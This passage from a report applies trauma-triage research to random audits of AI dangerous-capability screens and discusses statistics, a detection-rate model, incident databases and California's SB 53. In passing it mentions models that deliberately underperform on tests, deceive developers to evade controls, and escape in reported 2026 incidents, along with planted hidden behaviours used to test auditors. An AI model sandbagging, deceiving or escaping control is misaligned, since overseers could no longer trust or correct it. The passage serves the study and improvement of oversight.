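Adding these cases makes serious injuries look far more common than they are, so researchers have to give more weight to the people in the random sample, who represent everyone the study did not sample. Of the patients flagged by one MATTS tool, 71% were serious cases in the raw data and 10% were after weighting.

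### Who is missing from the registry

The English registry leaves out people who die before reaching hospital, people whom doctors declare dead on arrival without further treatment, and people over 65 with some common hip and pelvic fractures. MATTS also excluded anyone whom crews did not take to hospital, so it could not count patients whom crews examined and wrongly left at home, who would be the most extreme cases of undertriage.

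Fuller and colleagues assumed that a patient without a registry entry was not seriously injured. This is usually right, but when it is wrong, triage looks better than it is. In the study of crews' decisions, crews missed 513 of the 959 serious cases. If another 100 patients they ranked low were seriously injured but missing from the registry, undertriage would rise from 53% to 58%.

Defining serious injury by the treatment patients received can also hide missed patients. If someone needs an operation that the local hospital cannot perform, the records may show only that no operation took place, so the patient looks like a minor case whom the crew ranked correctly. AI evaluators face the same problem when a lab never runs the test that would have shown a risk to be serious.

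### A random audit of AI risks

The following audit procedure is an inference from medicine and nobody has tested it on AI.

1. Write down what counts as a serious risk before choosing the sample.
2. List every risk ranked "test later", "watch" or "no test needed", and choose from the list at random.
3. Give the chosen risks to a team that did not rank them and does not know their ranks.
4. Evaluate each one as thoroughly as a high-ranked risk, using the same version of the model that the screen tested.
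5. Record how many were serious, how many were not, and how many the team could not decide.

A team that knows a risk was ranked low may stop testing after the first reassuring result, so a coordinator should hide the rank. If the team receives only risks from the audit, it can guess that they were all ranked low. The coordinator should therefore mix in high-ranked risks that are waiting for a full evaluation.

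The audit has to use the same version of the model that the team screened, because models and their tools change. If the team tests a newer version and finds a dangerous ability, it will not know whether the screen was wrong or the ability is new.

The lab may already have a reliable safeguard against a risk ranked "no test needed", so auditors should count a miss in that category only when the test result would have changed a decision.

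If nobody can build a useful test for a risk ranked "watch", the team should report it as undecided instead of counting it as safe. If it audits ten risks, clears eight and cannot decide about two, the share of serious risks in the sample is between 0% and 20%. Fuller and colleagues used a similar method for patients with missing data, calculating results under both the best and worst assumptions.

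Auditing potentially catastrophic risks more often also makes sense, provided that the team corrects for this when it estimates how many serious risks it missed. Suppose ten of 40 low-ranked risks could be catastrophic. The team audits five of these and five of the other 30, and finds two serious risks, both in the first group. Each audited risk in that group represents two on the list, so the best estimate is four serious risks among the 40, or 10%. Without the correction, the team would estimate 20%, because two of the ten audited risks were serious.

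### How much a small audit can show

Suppose a team has 40 low-ranked risks and four of them are serious. If it audits five at random, it has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four, rising to 70% if it audits ten. The table also shows the chances if the audit recognises only half of the serious risks it examines.

| Risks audited, out of 40 | Chance of finding a serious one, perfect audit | Chance if the audit misses half |
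|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 70% | 42% |
| 20 | 95% | 69% |

A small audit is a reasonable way to discover that a screen misses serious risks, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If one of ten independent audits finds a serious risk, the 95% confidence interval for the share of low-ranked risks that are serious runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

If 20 independent audits of low-ranked risks find no serious ones, a team can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 14% of low-ranked risks are serious. If the share were 14%, 20 audits would still find none about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). If the audits miss half of the serious risks, that upper limit doubles to about 28%.

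These percentages are shares of the low-ranked risks, not undertriage rates. To calculate undertriage, the team also needs to know how many serious risks it ranked high. Suppose it ranks 20 of every 100 risks high and finds that ten of these are serious. If 14% of the other 80 are serious, the team has missed about 11 of 21 serious risks, an undertriage rate of just over half. Auditing 20 low-ranked risks and finding none serious would not rule this out.

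If the audit misses half of the serious risks, as many as 22 of the 80 could be serious, which would raise possible undertriage to 69%. But if the full evaluations of high-ranked risks also miss half, the figure returns to about 53%, because the team has undercounted both groups by the same proportion. Undertriage is therefore easier to interpret if the team tests both groups equally well.

The earlier budget of 100 evaluator-days left nine for audits, but a full evaluation takes 15. If the team saved these days from one model to the next, it could complete three audits over five models and would need 34 models to complete 20. Several teams could reach 20 sooner by pooling their results, although the combined figure would mean little if their screens differed greatly. Lowering the 95% limit to 5% would take 59 clean audits, or 885 evaluator-days.

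Audits can continue after a release because their main purpose is to measure what the screen missed. This makes them easier to schedule, but if an audit finds a serious risk, people may already be using the model.

### Checking the auditors

A team can estimate how much its audits miss by including cases whose answers it already knows. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in models to test automated auditing, and a coordinator could plant dangerous-looking but harmless abilities in the same way. If the auditors find six of ten planted abilities, they probably also miss many that models acquired in ordinary training. The comparison is inexact because planted abilities may be easier or harder to find.

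Better access should also reduce misses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that evaluators who can test only the public version of a model may see its safeguards instead of its abilities, and that limits on the number of prompts may leave them with too little data. It suggests that when a release decision depends on the result, evaluators could have full access to the model's internal workings and could train it further. An audit is a good candidate for this access, since repeating the original test under the same restrictions would probably repeat its mistakes.

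### A model of detection rates

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how likely a set of tests is to miss a dangerous model. They place every model and test on a single scale of danger. Each level has a detection rate, which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests. Evaluators estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

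The chance that the tests completely miss a model that has crossed a threshold is e^(−R), where e is about 2.718 and R is the detection rate added up over every level between the threshold and the model's true level. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and a model reaches 10. A constant detection rate of 0.5 gives an R of 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, and an 8% chance of a miss. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, R falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%.

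The table gives Bova and colleagues' illustrative results for two sets of tests. One set has four times the detection rate of the other at the levels it covers well.

| Where the tests work | Chance of a miss, weaker tests | Chance of a miss, stronger tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally well at every level | Just under 10% | Nearly 0% |
| Poorly above level 6 | 40% | About 10% |
| Poorly above level 6, with the threshold also above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

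In the last row, the stronger tests don't help, because they are stronger only at levels below the threshold. A team could have an excellent record with moderately dangerous models and still be almost certain to miss a very dangerous one. This supports auditing potentially catastrophic risks more often than others. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the most advanced abilities models already have and more severe ones they may acquire later.

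In another simulation, a lab invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under pressure from competitors. The early tests keep the estimate of danger accurate for a while. Once models outgrow them, the gap between estimated and actual danger widens suddenly, just past the threshold. A lab that audited its screens only in the early years would get a reassuring result and no warning of the change.

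The model depends on strong assumptions. It treats danger as a single quantity, although an AI system might be very good at hacking and poor at biology. It assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. It also treats misses at different levels as independent, although a system that deliberately underperforms might cause every test to miss the danger. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out detection rates from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR. A lab can use the formula to see where a gap in testing would do most harm, but to calculate its own miss rate it would also need to measure how often its tests detect serious risks.

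### What could serve as a registry for AI

Evaluators could add known serious risks to a random audit, as MATTS added known serious injuries, and check how the screen had ranked each one. They would have to find these risks independently of the screen. If eight of nine known risks were known only because the screen had flagged them, its sensitivity would appear to be 89%, however many other risks it had missed.

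| Source | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Harm that journalists, courts or regulators made public | Slow, technical or private harm, especially outside the English-language press |
| Mandatory reports | Serious incidents, mostly involving advanced models | Many near misses and smaller harms |
| Outside researchers' findings | Faults in the models that researchers can test | Risks that need longer or deeper access to find |
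| Later models' results | Abilities for which someone has built a better test | Risks that nobody tests again |

Public AI incident databases are the closest equivalent to a trauma registry. However, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of incidents recorded depends on how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. The count can therefore rise even if AI is becoming safer.

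Mengesha and colleagues' search for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm shows how unstable these counts are. They found two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all the cases must have come from the other three, which summarised broader warnings and company statements. The researchers treat such counts as a minimum and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide.

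The databases also record some kinds of harm better than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single reportable event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a similar point about technical incidents in which nobody dies, and notes that entries can take months to appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. An evaluator who relied on these records would conclude that screens mostly miss sudden, visible harm by well-known companies.

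Even trends in incident reports are hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. Companies' own figures have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it.

### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to disclose incidents that journalists would never hear about. Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while companies behind high-risk AI systems report them to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

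California's law, SB 53, is narrower. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

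Only the fourth covers a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

California said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Until the law is extended, a record built only from mandatory Californian reports could leave out some of the most informative incidents.

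Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. MATTS worked because researchers could link each patient's outcome to the crew's decision. Outside evaluators will not be able to link an anonymous incident to the rank a lab gave the risk, so the state or the lab would have to make the comparison.

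*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. For measuring undertriage, the most useful addition to these incident reports would be a confidential field showing how the risk was ranked before the incident and when it was last tested.

### Learning from researchers and later models

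Outside researchers can find a dangerous ability before it causes harm, so their findings could reveal misses that incident records would not. However, they choose what to study, and they can test some models much more easily than others. One good demonstration can prove that a lab ranked a risk too low, but if nobody has published one, that may be because nobody has looked.

A later model's results can also give evaluators reason to recheck an earlier model. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, the old model's low rank may still have been correct, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the UK institute's hardest network suggests. To check the old ranking, evaluators need to run the new test on the old model with equally good elicitation. They can do this only if the lab keeps the old model available in its original form. *Expanding External Access* recommends such continued access so that researchers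 can repeat earlier evaluations, and the same access would make later audits possible.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

About 20,000 people in England suffer major trauma each year, and about 5,400 of them die. Researchers can therefore measure triage errors from past deaths and injuries, but AI evaluators cannot wait for a similar record of catastrophes.

A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Assuming the risk stayed constant, it would take 299 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance was below 1%. AI models change far too quickly for this calculation to be useful.

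Near misses happen more often than catastrophes and can show that a safeguard failed or that a screen underestimated an ability. But evaluators cannot easily tell how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and companies may not notice the ones in which a model got past their monitoring. A random audit can find a dangerous ability before it causes an incident, if the risk is on the list and the auditors have a test that can detect the ability.
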